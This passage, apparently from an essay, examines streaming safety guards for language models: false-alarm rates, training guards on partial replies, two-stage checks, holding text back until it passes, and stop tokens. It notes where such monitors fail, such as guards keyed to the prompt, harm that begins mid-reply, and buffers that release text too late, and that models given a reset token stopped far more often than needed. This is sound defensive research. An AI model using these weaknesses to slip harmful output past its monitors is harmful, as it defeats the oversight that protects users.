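A streaming version of Qwen3Guard wrongly stopped 12.6% of the same safe replies. SentGuard, which was trained on unfinished replies, wrongly stopped an average of 7.4% across five test sets. Training a guard on unfinished text may therefore matter as much as reducing the number of checks.

Lenin and colleagues found a more serious kind of correlation in the first version of their guard, which scores every token. They tested it on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The guard correctly flagged only the harmful reply in just 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe reply alone.

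The guard was evidently responding mainly to the prompt, so its hundreds of checks on a reply mostly repeated a single check of the request. The cause was probably the training data, in which nearly 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token. The guard could learn to score well without using later tokens, much as safety training can teach a model to refuse without teaching it to recover.

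The researchers then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new replies, in pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. About half of the harmful ones began safely. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained guards produced one with 38% fewer false alarms across six test sets. Giving the retrained copy a larger share of the average caught more harm that began partway through a reply but lowered overall accuracy.

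Requiring two alarms in a row is a simple way to reduce false stops. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, this would cut the share of 1,000-token replies wrongly stopped from 63% to about 0.1%. But false alarms on neighbouring tokens probably aren't independent. If one gave a 30% chance of another on the next token, the share would be about 19%. Lenin and colleagues' guard stops a reply after two fairly suspicious tokens in a row or a single very suspicious one, so it can still catch a very short harmful answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also filters out stray alarms before it counts a reply as unsafe.

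Another option is to have the first alarm trigger a closer look. If a second classifier reviewed the 63% of harmless replies flagged by the token-level checks and wrongly confirmed 1% of those alarms, the system would stop about 0.6% of harmless replies. Anthropic uses this approach, so its first check, which takes little compute, can raise many more alarms than users would tolerate as refusals.

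The second check should work differently from the first. In Reason's model, as Norman describes it, safeguards are like slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful replies will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Anthropic found that a probe inside the model and a classifier outside it seem to detect partly different signals, so combining them can work better than using either alone.

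### Holding text back until it passes

Lenin and colleagues point out that by the time a guard stops a reply, it has usually let some harmful tokens through. For the most dangerous subjects, they recommend holding back a short stretch of text before showing it.

SentGuard does this for every reply. While the model writes one chunk, the guard checks the text up to the end of the previous one, and the user sees a chunk only after it has passed. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds. If the model waited for every check, a 16-chunk reply would take 576 milliseconds longer to finish. When checking and writing overlap, the delay is

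delay = (M − 1) · max(0, D − c) + D

where M is the number of chunks, D is the time for one check and c is the time the model needs to write a chunk. A model that produces 160 tokens a second needs about 63 milliseconds for a chunk, so only the final check adds any delay.

These figures come from simulated replies and leave out the wait for the first words. At 40 tokens a second, the first chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write and another 36 to check, so the user waits almost 0.3 seconds before seeing anything. That delay seems minor for a chatbot, though it might matter more in a spoken conversation.

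Holding text back protects the user only if the guard detects the harm before it releases the text. If it detects a harmful passage one chunk too late, the first part is already on the screen. A longer buffer would help, but the user would wait longer.

### A stop that is easy to make but not automatic

Speakers often continue a sentence they know is wrong until they have a correction ready. Haiku likewise began refusing at the start of a new sentence, where the change was easy to express. Both cases suggest giving a model a very short way to stop that works even in the middle of a word.

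The single word "sorry" in decoupled refusal training and the reset token in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* come close to this, but neither experiment shows whether a short stop is better than a long one. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same examples, one with a single stop token and the other with a full sentence of refusal. A separate check avoids the problem because the software can end the reply and show a fixed message.

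Stopping can become a habit when it is easy. Norman admits to closing programs without saving because the warning will offer to save the file. Models with a reset token likewise used it much more often than they needed to.

Training on examples where stopping would be wrong should help, provided they come with similar examples where stopping is right. In one early attempt, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The guard's false-alarm rate halved, but its detection rate fell by 17 percentage points because it had begun to treat whole subjects as safe. Pairs of safe and harmful replies to the same prompt could also teach a model when to stop itself, though this is untested. Since the prompt would be the same, the model would have to rely on what it had written.

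### Did engineers need the comparison?

An engineer could reasonably object that none of these designs required any psychology. Yu and colleagues cite no research on human error, yet they built something very like an interlock to solve the practical problems of delay and unfinished text. Interlocks and the practice of ignoring a single stray signal both come from engineering, and the calculation of false stops is ordinary probability.

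The comparison could even have done harm. HSE says that relying on training to deal with slips is a common error in managing human failure. A developer who applied that advice to a model might never have tried recovery training, which turned out to be one of the more effective remedies.

The objection is mostly right about the mechanisms, since engineers had already found nearly all of them. The taxonomy is more useful for predicting where each one will fail. An average attack success rate combines failures in which the model still recognises harm with failures in which it has reasoned that there is none. If confirmation works as it does in people, asking the model about its own reply should catch many more of the first group than of the second. Researchers could test this by sorting the failures into these groups first, then measuring how many the question catches in each. If it caught both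 equally well, the distinction between slips and mistakes would help little in choosing this kind of check.
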